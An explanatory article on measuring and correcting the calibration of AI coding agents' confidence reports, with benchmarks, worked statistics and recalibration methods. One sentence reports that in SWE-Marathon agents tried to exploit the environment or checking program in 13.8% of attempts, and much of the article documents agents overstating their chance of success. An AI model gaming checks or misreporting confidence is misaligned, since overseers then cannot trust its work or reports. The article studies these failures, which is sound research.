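# Calibration of confidence reports from AI coding agents

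## What a coding agent's confidence report is and how it is checked

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. It runs inside a program, called the harness, that supplies its tools and sets its limits. A confidence report is the agent's statement of how likely its work is to succeed, usually given as a number such as 80%, though some systems use a grade or a colour. To check such reports, researchers collect many of them and compare them with whether each piece of work was later judged a success. If about 80% of the changes reported at 80% work, the reports are calibrated at that level. A single report proves very little either way, because even when reports are calibrated, about 20% of the changes reported at 80% should fail.

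### One task, from issue to verdict

Most of the research uses real bugs from open-source software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives one from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-posed task. A user filed an issue (a bug report or request in a project's public tracker) reporting that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The code used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository (the project's stored code and history) from before the fix. It has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value for this expression, edit the file and submit a patch (the set of code changes).

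An evaluation program then applies the patch and runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests failed on the old code and must now pass, including one that checks that `kernS` returns the right result for the expression in the issue. Others passed on the old code and must still pass, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The program labels the patch a success if it passes every test and a failure otherwise. A study of confidence can compare the agent's reports only with this success label.

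The label can be wrong. In another task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a function that ignored one of its arguments. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent that sensibly made the argument work and reported 90% confidence would be recorded as overconfident.

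Both tasks come from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the first of a family of benchmarks. It contains 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python repositories, each paired with the change that the developers eventually accepted. The best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the issues.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, after professional developers had screened 1,699 of the originals for vague issues and unfair tests. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 re-examined tasks, and leading models that could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. (The 138 were tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, so the rate across all 500 is probably lower.)

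*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories split into a public set, a held-out set and a commercial set from startups' private code. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

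These faults do not fully cancel out in a study of confidence. Tests that are too strict fail good patches and make an agent look more overconfident than it is, while tests that check too little have the opposite effect. A model may also be right and confident because it remembers the official fix, which will not help it on new code.

### Before, during and after the work

An agent can report its confidence at any point in a task, and the timing determines how the report can be used. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, test three points. Before the work, an agent gets the issue and may look through the repository, but it cannot run code or change anything. Its estimate can help someone decide whether to delegate the task. During the work, they ask for estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, when a low number could be a reason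 to stop the run or call in a person. Afterwards, an agent examines the finished patch, and its estimate could be used to decide whether a human reviews the patch. In the paper's opening example, the patch failed, though the estimates were 72% before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% for the finished patch. A further agent, told to look for bugs, still gave 85%.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ask for estimates much more often. Their agents may make up to 70 tool calls on a task, and after each one the model estimates the chance that it will eventually succeed. In a separate experiment, they tie the early estimate to a decision. They offer a model a series of small coding contracts, which it may accept or decline. The model earns a dollar for each accepted contract that succeeds and loses a dollar for each that fails.

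With those stakes, accepting a change is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above one half. Real stakes are rarely so even. If a bad change does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the break-even point is 90%. If a model reports 90% confidence but its changes succeed only 60% of the time, accepting them causes an average net loss per task of three times the benefit of a good change, even though the reported confidence implies breaking even.

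Once an agent has finished its work, its confidence report mainly helps a team decide how carefully to review the code. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) sketches a policy that a team might adopt: review high-confidence code lightly, read medium-confidence code with care, and reject low-confidence code or change the prompt. This policy is sensible only if the reported confidence matches how often the code is correct.

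Asking for confidence both before and after an attempt goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one set-up, the model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true. The researchers called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). In the other, they trained the model to predict, before any answer existed, whether it would get the question right. They called this P(IK), for "I know".

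The questions included trivia, arithmetic and short Python functions. Large models were fairly good at judging whether their own answers were correct when the prompt contained worked examples. When a model was trained to predict P(IK) on trivia alone, its predictions were still useful for distinguishing the coding questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those questions. Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to P(IS), "probability that I succeed", where success depends on a long series of edits and commands.

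### What the number refers to

An "80" from an agent might be a probability or a quality score out of 100. If it is a probability, about 80% of patches rated 80 should pass, and enough outcomes can show it to be wrong. A patch that deserves a quality score of 80 may still be certain to fail, if the hidden tests cover the case it gets wrong. The scale alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, so it helps to read the prompt before the results. Kaddour and colleagues, for example, use a scale from 0 to 100 but ask their agents for the chance of success.

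A colour grade ranks changes by confidence but doesn't give a probability. Users can count how often "green" changes succeed, but they can't call green overconfident until someone specifies the success rate it stands for. A bare claim that the work is done is either true or false, with no degrees of confidence, and most people will take it to mean close to 100%.

The reports described so far in agent studies are all numbers that the model writes when asked. Researchers can also compute a confidence from the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. This confidence can be high for wrong code, because token probability measures how expected the text is, and plenty of wrong code looks ordinary. In an example from Spiess and colleagues, GPT-3.5 completed a line of Python with an average token probability of 91%, and the line had a bug. Across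 thousands of such completions, only 52% of those with an average above 90% passed the tests.

The product of the token probabilities also shrinks as a patch gets longer. For a thousand tokens at 99% each, it is about 0.00004, which is useless as an estimate of whether the patch works. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that some companies don't expose these probabilities.

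Another approach is to run the model several times and measure how much the attempts agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach along with the other two. Like a stated number, it needs no access to the model's internals. Two correct patches may have almost no lines in common, so the comparison has to be based on what the programs do. The method also requires several full runs, and the attempts can all share the same mistake.

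Stated confidence numbers are easy to collect and work with any model, which probably explains their popularity. Barkan and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence strongly predicted which of their contracts it accepted. This is some evidence that the numbers are connected to the model's behaviour and aren't just text, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate.

Finally, an agent may forecast its own success or another agent's. When Barkan and colleagues interrupt an agent after a tool call, it estimates the outcome of its own run. Kaddour and colleagues use a second agent, with different instructions, to judge the first agent's prospects or its patch. Both agents use the same underlying model, to separate the effect of seeing more from the effect of being a more capable model. People tend to call both methods "self-assessment", although the second agent did not do the work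 it judges.

Forecasts made before the work must also account for variation between runs, because the same model can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this variation as a property in its own right and measures it by running every task repeatedly. If a model solves a task in three runs out of five, 60% is about the best forecast anyone can make for a run, even though each run will either pass or fail. Once the patch exists, a perfect judge would answer 0% or 100%, because the question is now whether that particular patch works.

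### Calibration and discrimination

Spiess and colleagues explain calibration using weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. But a forecaster can meet this standard and still be of little help. For example, suppose two imaginary agents each attempt 130 tasks and succeed on 91 of them, or 70%.

| Agent | Reported confidence | Tasks | Successes |
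|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 130 | 91 |
| B | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 15 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the team has time to review 50 patches from each. Agent A's reports don't show which patches are more likely to fail, so the team picks 50 at random and can expect to find 15 of the 39 failures. With agent B, the team reviews the 50 patches marked 30% and finds 35 failures, leaving 4 among the 80 patches it didn't review.

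Agents A and B differ in discrimination, which is how well their confidence numbers separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counted as half. Perfect separation scores 1. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and agent B scores about 0.87.

Discrimination doesn't guarantee calibration either. If agent B reported 99% instead of 95% and 80% instead of 30% on the same tasks, its AUROC would still be 0.87 because the order of the reports would be unchanged. But its average confidence would be about 92%, while it succeeds 70% of the time. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone with a record of past outcomes can see that this agent succeeds 30% of the time when it reports 80%, and can correct its later reports, at least while the tasks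 and the agent stay the same. That kind of correction wouldn't help agent A, because its reports are all identical.

So a good calibration score is not very impressive on its own. As Spiess and colleagues point out, a forecaster that always gives the base rate (the overall share of tasks on which the agent succeeds) gets an almost perfect score on the most common measure of calibration error. Agent A does this by always reporting 70%. A manager can weigh that figure against the consequences of failure when deciding whether to give the agent this kind of work at all, but it can't help anyone choose between patches.

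### Changes that nobody reads

A bad confidence report does limited harm if a developer reads every patch, because the developer may catch the mistake anyway. It does more harm when the developer uses the report to decide what to read.

Agents now produce more than people can comfortably check, and they still fail often. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models in November 2026 on 100 tasks chosen for difficulty. The median reference solution changes 471 lines. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 67.3% and 63.7% of the available credit. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

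Longer jobs are harder to check. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, an average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, too many for a person to realistically read. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of the attempts the agent tried to exploit the environment or the checking program to get around the intended work.

Suppose a team merges every patch reported at 95% confidence without reading it. If 95% of these patches succeed, the team will merge four failures in 80 patches, as with agent B. If only 60% succeed, it will merge 32.

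## How a reliability curve is built

A reliability curve plots observed success rate against stated confidence, so a team can use one to see how often patches reported at 95% succeed. Weather forecasters have used such plots for decades, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) cites a 1977 paper on them by Murphy and Winkler. Researchers have published curves for coding agents on SWE-bench Pro, but an invented set of 100 tasks is easier to check by hand.

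### From 100 tasks to five points

The team first fixes the sample of tasks, because dropping tasks after seeing the results could move the curve almost anywhere. It should also record how it chose the tasks, since the choice affects the base rate. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses only the 306 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators thought would take a person more than 15 minutes. The research institute Epoch AI runs its evaluations on the 484 tasks from the same benchmark that it could validate on its own infrastructure, as described on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The same agent could have different curves on these two samples.

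Next, the team asks the agent for its confidence and stores the answer with the exact prompt, model and harness before anyone knows the verdict. If the agent reports at several points in a run, each point needs its own curve, since Lin and colleagues found that pooling the reports can hide overconfidence that appears late.

Then the evaluation program runs the hidden tests, and the team records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Any mistakes in the tests cause errors in the curve.

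Now the team groups the reports. Suppose the agent gave only five different answers, so that each answer can be a group. (Real reports usually vary more. A group then covers a range, such as 90% to 100%, and the team plots its mean confidence.)

| Confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 65% | 15 | 4 | 27% | 11% to 52% |
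| 75% | 25 | 8 | 32% | 17% to 52% |
| 85% | 30 | 11 | 37% | 22% to 54% |
| 95% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% |

Each group becomes one point on the plot, with confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical. A calibrated agent's points would lie near the diagonal, where the two are equal. All five points here are well below it. The plot should also show group sizes, because otherwise a point from 10 tasks looks the same as a point from 1,000.

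The intervals show how much chance could have affected each success rate. The agent succeeded on 9 of the 20 tasks it reported at 95%, but its long-run success rate at that confidence could plausibly be from 26% to 66%. These are Wilson intervals, which work well in small groups. The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can fail badly. For five successes in five tasks, it has zero width, at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

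Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova compared the methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), using 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. The two are nearly the same for 9 successes out of 20.

The 100 tasks are enough to show that this agent is badly overconfident. If its 95% reports were calibrated, it would get at least 17 out of 20 right in about 98% of samples, but it got 9. There are too few tasks to show that it succeeds more often when it is more confident, because all five intervals overlap and contain the agent's base rate of 35%.

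### Turning the curve into numbers

The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, the mean confidence minus the base rate. Here the mean confidence is 0.785 and the base rate is 0.35, so the gap is 0.435.

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the distance between confidence and success rate in each group, ignores its direction, and weights it by the group's share of the tasks:

ECE = 0.10 × 0.250 + 0.15 × 0.383 + 0.25 × 0.430 + 0.30 × 0.483 + 0.20 × 0.500 = 0.435

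The overconfidence gap and the ECE are equal here because the agent is overconfident in every group. They differ when an agent is overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others. Suppose an agent reports 50% confidence on half its tasks and 90% on the other half, and succeeds on 70% of each. Its overconfidence gap is 0, but its ECE is 0.20. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls measures of overall bias "very crude" for this reason.

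Agent A, which reported its base rate of 70% every time, would get a perfect ECE of 0. This agent would too if it had answered 35% on all 100 tasks. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on every previously known calibration measure, always reporting the base rate scores at least as well as reporting the true probability of each outcome.

Something close to this happens with real agents. King and colleagues computed a confidence from the probabilities that a second language model assigned to the tokens of the agent's last action. On SWE-bench Verified, this confidence had an ECE of only 0.10 because its mean (0.69) happened to be near the success rate (0.73), but it separated successes from failures no better than guessing. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial corrections can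 look state of the art when researchers report only calibration and accuracy, and argues for reporting other scores as well.

One such score, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A 95% report scores 0.0025 if the patch succeeds and 0.9025 if it fails. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The invented agent scores 0.4185, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50% or the 0.2275 it would get by always answering 35%.

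Murphy's decomposition shows where the 0.4185 comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.4185 = 0.1946 − 0.0036 + 0.2275

Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's confidence and its success rate, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the base rate, so it is high when success rates differ a lot between groups. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate (0.35 × 0.65), and the confidence reports don't affect it.

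Almost all of the agent's avoidable loss is in the reliability term. Its resolution is close to zero because its groups succeed at similar rates. The agent would have scored slightly better, 0.417, if it had answered 78.5% every time, because its confidence rises by 40 points from the lowest group to the highest, while its success rate rises by only 15.

Brier scores from different samples aren't directly comparable, because the uncertainty term changes with the base rate. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks can get 0.0475 by always answering 95%. The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the agent with a forecaster that always gives the base rate:

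Skill = 1 − (agent's Brier score ÷ base-rate Brier score) = 1 − 0.4185 ÷ 0.2275 = −0.84

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and the constant forecaster scores 0. Readers also need to check whether a higher published score is better or worse. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, which would give this agent 0.58.

AUROC measures only discrimination and is calculated by pairing every success with every failure. The 35 successes and 65 failures make 2,275 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 1,043 pairs, and the two tie in 509, which count as half, so AUROC is (1,043 + 254.5) ÷ 2,275, or about 0.57. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.69 by a standard approximation, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

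How ties are treated matters a lot when an agent reports only a few distinct confidence values. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only the pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure. Applied literally to this agent, it gives 0.46, which would suggest that the agent tends to be slightly more confident when it fails than when it succeeds.

### Choices that change the picture

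#### Groups of equal width or equal size

The invented groups each cover 10 points of confidence but hold anywhere from 10 to 30 tasks. The team could instead sort the reports by confidence and divide them into groups of 20. Equal-sized groups avoid points on the curve based on only two or three tasks, but a single group may then cover a wide range of confidence.

King and colleagues recalculated their results with 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20 groups, using both equal-sized and equal-width groups. When they simply asked GPT-5.6 Sol how likely the finished work on SWE-bench Verified was to be correct, ECE was 0.20 for every number of equal-sized groups and 0.21 for every number of equal-width groups. Such stability is expected when a judge is very overconfident. If average confidence exceeds accuracy in every group, ECE equals the overconfidence gap however the groups are drawn.

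The number of groups matters more when the errors are small. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of long tasks with only 73 runs for each of three agent models, the ECE of the token-probability measure rose from 0.11 with 5 equal-width groups to 0.17 with 20.

#### Small samples

ECE tends to be too high in small samples, as that rise illustrates. Even a perfectly calibrated agent will have some groups above the diagonal and some below it by chance. ECE counts all these deviations as errors, so those above the diagonal don't cancel those below it. If a perfectly calibrated agent gave the same 100 reports as the invented one, its expected ECE would be about 0.07, not 0.

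Smaller groups raise the expected ECE further. If each of the 100 reports had its own group, the same perfectly calibrated agent would have an expected ECE of about 0.31. A single outcome can only be 0 or 1, so even a correct forecast of 60% would differ from it by 0.4 or 0.6.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias in simulations modelled on image classifiers. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and using groups of equal size reduced it. The paper recommends two alternatives to ordinary ECE. The first estimates the part of the error due to chance and subtracts it. The second uses the largest number of equal-sized groups for which the success rate still rises from each group to the next.

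The bias can also lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues checked which of three methods scored best on each measure. The top method under ordinary ECE was also the top method under their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers. With the version that uses rising success rates, the two matched for seven.

None of this changes the conclusion that the invented agent is miscalibrated, because its ECE of 0.435 is far above 0.07. But an agent with an ECE of 0.08 on 100 tasks might be perfectly calibrated.

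#### Round numbers

When language models report confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they mostly use a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100% on 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those. These weren't coding tasks, but it is worth checking for the same pattern when drawing a coding agent's curve.

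When reports cluster on a few values like this, most equal-width groups are empty, and equal-sized groups have to split identical reports. King and colleagues leave tied reports in their original order, so a tied report's group depends on its position in the file. It seems better to plot a point for each common answer and show how many reports it represents.

A model that reports only a few distinct confidence values also leaves few places to set a threshold. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. A user who set aside the least confident 23.6% of the labels could get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user would have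 to set aside 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

How the curve is drawn between thresholds can change which method looks best. Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked five ways of getting a confidence score by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers set aside. Measuring agreement between repeated answers ranked first when they joined the points with straight lines and last when they used steps. They argue for steps because straight lines credit a method with results at thresholds that don't exist.

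One partial remedy is to use a scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang found that all their models separated right from wrong answers somewhat better on this scale. Another is to average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, which requires access to the token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this and got at least 630 distinct values on each dataset.

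#### Crashed runs and missing reports

Suppose the agent had also attempted ten more tasks, reported 85% confidence on each before starting, and then crashed on all ten. If the team leaves these runs out, the gap stays at 0.435. If it counts them as failures, the base rate falls to 32%, the mean confidence rises to 79%, and the gap grows to 0.473.

A crashed run should count as a failure if the confidence report is used to decide whether to delegate a task, but it doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to merge a finished patch. King and colleagues study finished work, so they leave out runs that crashed, along with those whose records were too long for the judging model. This left 900 of 918 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Excluding so few runs can't have changed their results much.

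An agent may also refuse to give a number, or give an unusable one. Filling in 50% would invent a report. Dropping the task can bias the curve if the agent tends to refuse on hard tasks. A published curve should come with the number of tasks that lack a usable report and the agent's success rate on them.

#### Several runs of the same task

A hundred reports could come from 100 tasks, or from 20 tasks that the agent attempted five times each. The second set contains less information, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers as independent. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly results in the same cluster move together. (A cluster here is all the runs of one task.)

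Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions. The clustered errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the naive ones. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for analysing evaluations, includes this correction.

Extra runs still help, up to a point. In an example from Miller where task difficulty is spread evenly, running every task a second time cuts the variance of the average score by a third. More runs can cut it by at most two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which tasks are in the sample.

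#### Tasks from the same repository

Tasks from the same repository are also clustered, because they share code, conventions and a testing style, and because a model may have memorized some repositories better than others. In the original SWE-bench, 850 of the 2,294 tasks (37%) come from the web framework Django, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose the 100 invented tasks came from five repositories with 20 tasks each, and the results within a repository had a correlation of 0.1. By Miller's formula, even this low correlation would increase the standard error of the base rate by a factor of 1.7 and widen its 95% interval from about 26% to 44% to about 19% to 51%. The Wilson intervals for the five groups would also be too narrow, since they assume independent tasks.

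A team can allow for this by resampling whole repositories. It draws repositories at random with replacement until it has as many as it started with, takes all the tasks from each one, and recalculates the curve and scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each quantity. Resampling individual tasks would produce intervals that ignore the correlation between tasks from the same repository.

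Resampling whole repositories works poorly when there are few of them. With the 12 in SWE-bench, about 35% of the resamples would contain no Django tasks, while others would include Django several times. Clustered standard errors have a similar weakness, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they still gave intervals too narrow in small samples. Adding 50 tasks from new repositories is probably more useful than adding 50 from Django.

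### Curves that choose their own groups

The shape of a curve can depend heavily on the number of groups. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups and got three drastically different curves.

Their alternative, called CORP, lets the data determine the groups. It assumes that the true success rate never falls as confidence rises. The procedure starts with one group for each distinct confidence value. Wherever a group has a lower success rate than the group with the next lower confidence, the procedure merges the two, and it repeats this until the rates no longer fall. Fitting a curve under this one constraint is called isotonic regression.

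In the invented example, only one merger is necessary. The agent succeeded on 30% of the tasks where it reported 55% confidence but on 27% of those where it reported 65%. The two groups together have 7 successes in 25 tasks, so the curve is flat at 28% over both values and then rises to 32%, 37% and 45%.

CORP also has its own version of Murphy's decomposition, which, unlike the original, stays exact when nearly every report has a different value. The two versions nearly agree for the invented agent, where CORP gives 0.1945 for miscalibration and 0.0035 for discrimination.

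The method has two kinds of uncertainty band. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows where a calibrated agent's curve would usually fall. A confidence band lies around the estimated curve and shows where the true curve might be. Both assume that tasks are independent, so clustering by repository is still a problem.

Using CORP also means assuming that an agent succeeds at least as often when it reports higher confidence. If an agent really did worse at 95% than at 85%, perhaps because it was most confident on tasks it had misunderstood, the CORP curve would be flat there. Plotting the raw group rates next to the curve helps readers see the drop.

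### Correcting the reports

Recalibration uses a function fitted to past reports and outcomes to replace each stated confidence with a better one. The invented agent shows how the three common methods differ.

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence reports using a single number T, called the temperature. The usual source for it is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The method divides the logarithm of the odds by T and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 2.94. With T = 2, this becomes 1.47, which converts back to a confidence of 81%.

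But temperature scaling can't calibrate the invented agent. A confidence above 50% stays above 50% however large T is, and this agent succeeds less than half the time in every group. At best, scaling would move every report close to 50%, which would leave an ECE of 0.15. King and colleagues capped T at 15 in their own fits, for cases where the best value would otherwise be infinite.

Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another. The second number lets it shift all the reports down together. Fitted to the 100 tasks, the multiplier is about 0.29 and the shift about −1.06. A report of 95% then becomes 45%, and one of 55% becomes 27%. (A report of exactly 100% has infinite odds, so it needs to become something like 99.9% before either method will work.)

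Isotonic regression can also correct the reports, by replacing each one with the height of the CORP curve at that point. In this example, 95% becomes 45%, and both 55% and 65% become 28%. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, while Platt scaling assumes a particular smooth shape. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) calls isotonic regression more powerful but more prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in one sample.

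Platt scaling keeps the reports in the same order here, so AUROC is still 0.57. But recalibration helps when a decision depends on the number itself. If accepting a bad patch loses as much as accepting a good one gains, the break-even point is 50%. A team using the raw reports would then accept all 100 patches, with 65 losses and 35 gains, while a team using the corrected reports would accept none.

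The gain is less certain with real models. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) applied all three methods to seven models that look for defects and vulnerabilities in code. The corrections often improved the calibration scores, but they didn't consistently improve decisions about which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person.

Recalibration also needs a test on data that wasn't used to fit it. The isotonic correction has an ECE of 0 on the 100 tasks it was fitted to, because the corrected numbers are the observed success rates on those tasks. This doesn't show how accurate the correction will be on the next 100 tasks. The highest corrected confidence, 45%, comes from 20 patches, and if 12 of the next 20 succeed, it will be off by 15 points.

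Rathnasuriya and Yang follow the standard procedure of fitting each correction on one part of the data, freezing it, and applying it once to a separate test set. For coding agents, the split should keep each repository entirely on one side, or the test will be too easy.

A correction that passes such a test may still fail on a different kind of task. King and colleagues fitted temperatures on a development set of synthetic bugs and office workflows, then applied them to the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. The ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.22 for the token-probability measure and from 0.09 to 0.13 for their own method.

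## Calibration of models that write code, from single functions to repositories

Researchers were recalibrating code-writing models before coding agents came into wide use. Spiess and colleagues posted the first broad study in February 2024 and presented it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2025. The models they studied answered once, without running the code.

### Lines, functions and one-line bugs

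The study covers GPT-3.5, Codex and the smaller CodeGen2 on three kinds of task. In line completion, the model fills in a missing line in a function from a real Python project. In function synthesis, it writes a short Python function from a description. In program repair, it rewrites a line that contains a known bug. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests, except on the repair benchmark ManySStuBs4J, which has no tests, so a fix had to match the developers' text exactly.

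Spiess and colleagues measured confidence in several ways. They calculated the average and the product of the token probabilities. They also showed the model its own answer and either asked it to write a number or measured P(True). For GPT-3.5, the results were:

| Task and benchmark | Success rate | ECE of the stated number | Skill of the stated number after Platt scaling | Best skill of any measure after Platt scaling |
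|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, DyPyBench | 33% | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Synthesis, HumanEval | 65% | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthesis, MBPP | 72% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Repair, Defects4J | 19% | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Repair, ManySStubs4J | 20% | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The stated number is the measure closest to an agent's confidence report. Platt scaling removed its overconfidence but left almost nothing useful, with a skill score never above 0.02 for any of the three models. Other measures did somewhat better. A skill score of 0.15 is respectable, since Germany's weather service, which the paper cites for comparison, treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

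Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but the change overstates how well it worked. Much of the drop came from what Spiess and colleagues call bucket collapse, in which, when a confidence measure is uninformative, Platt scaling moves all its reports close to the base rate.

Program repair was the hardest case. GPT-3.5's average token probability had an ECE of 0.73 on Defects4J, the worst in the study. Platt scaling again brought average confidence close to the actual success rate but added little skill. Spiess and colleagues write that it didn't improve skill for any repair measure, although their table shows skill scores of up to 0.05 for Codex on ManySStubs4J. The data may partly explain these results, since Defects4J supplied only 120 bugs and exact matching rejects correct fixes that use different code. On line completion, where the researchers could compare exact matching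 with test results, about half of the GPT-3.5 lines that passed the tests didn't match the original.

The best result on line completion came from putting five of GPT-3.5's earlier completions in the prompt, each marked right or wrong, before asking it about the new one. Examples similar to the new completion gave a skill of 0.08, or 0.15 after Platt scaling, while random examples didn't help. Like recalibration, this method requires a record of past outcomes.

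That store of outcomes has to be reasonably large and come from similar tasks. Platt scaling sometimes needed more than 64 outcomes before it helped, and it kept improving into the hundreds. For GPT-3.5, a correction fitted on one function-writing benchmark worked almost as well on the other. But when the researchers fitted a correction to the product of token probabilities on line completion and applied it to whole functions, the average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. This is presumably because a function has many more tokens than a line, so the product is far smaller.

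Some of the same researchers later worked with the toolmaker JetBrains on how to show confidence in a code editor. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues) found that the 153 professional developers in its design study preferred colours to numbers. Colours may be easier to read, but they can't give more information than the scores they represent.

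### The least likely token

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, explained why confidence in code repairs had been so hard to calibrate. A fix mostly copies existing code, so the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and averaging their probabilities hides its uncertainty about the few that determine whether the fix is right. Suppose the model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token fix a probability of 0.99, but gives the one that matters, a changed operator, only 0.30. The average is 0.98, but the minimum is 0.30.

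The researchers therefore tried the probability of the least likely token as the confidence score. They tested 14 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 777 bugs, 1,041 vulnerabilities and 900 code-review comments from real repositories. Each model revised the code in a single response. They fitted Platt scaling on separate training sets.

On the bugs, the average token probability again stayed mostly within a narrow range after Platt scaling. Its values fell in at most three of ten equal-width groups for every model, while those of the minimum token probability fell in five to nine. With the minimum as the confidence score, the published Brier scores and success rates imply a skill score of about 0.2 for the median model, well above any in the earlier repair results.

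But success here meant reproducing the developers' fix exactly. Token probability measures how expected a piece of text is, so it may predict a match with the usual fix better than it predicts whether the code works. The vulnerability results are consistent with this. Median skill was about 0.1, by the same calculation, when success meant bringing the code closer to the developers' text, but no model's skill was above about 0.05 when success meant passing a static analyser, which checks code without running it.

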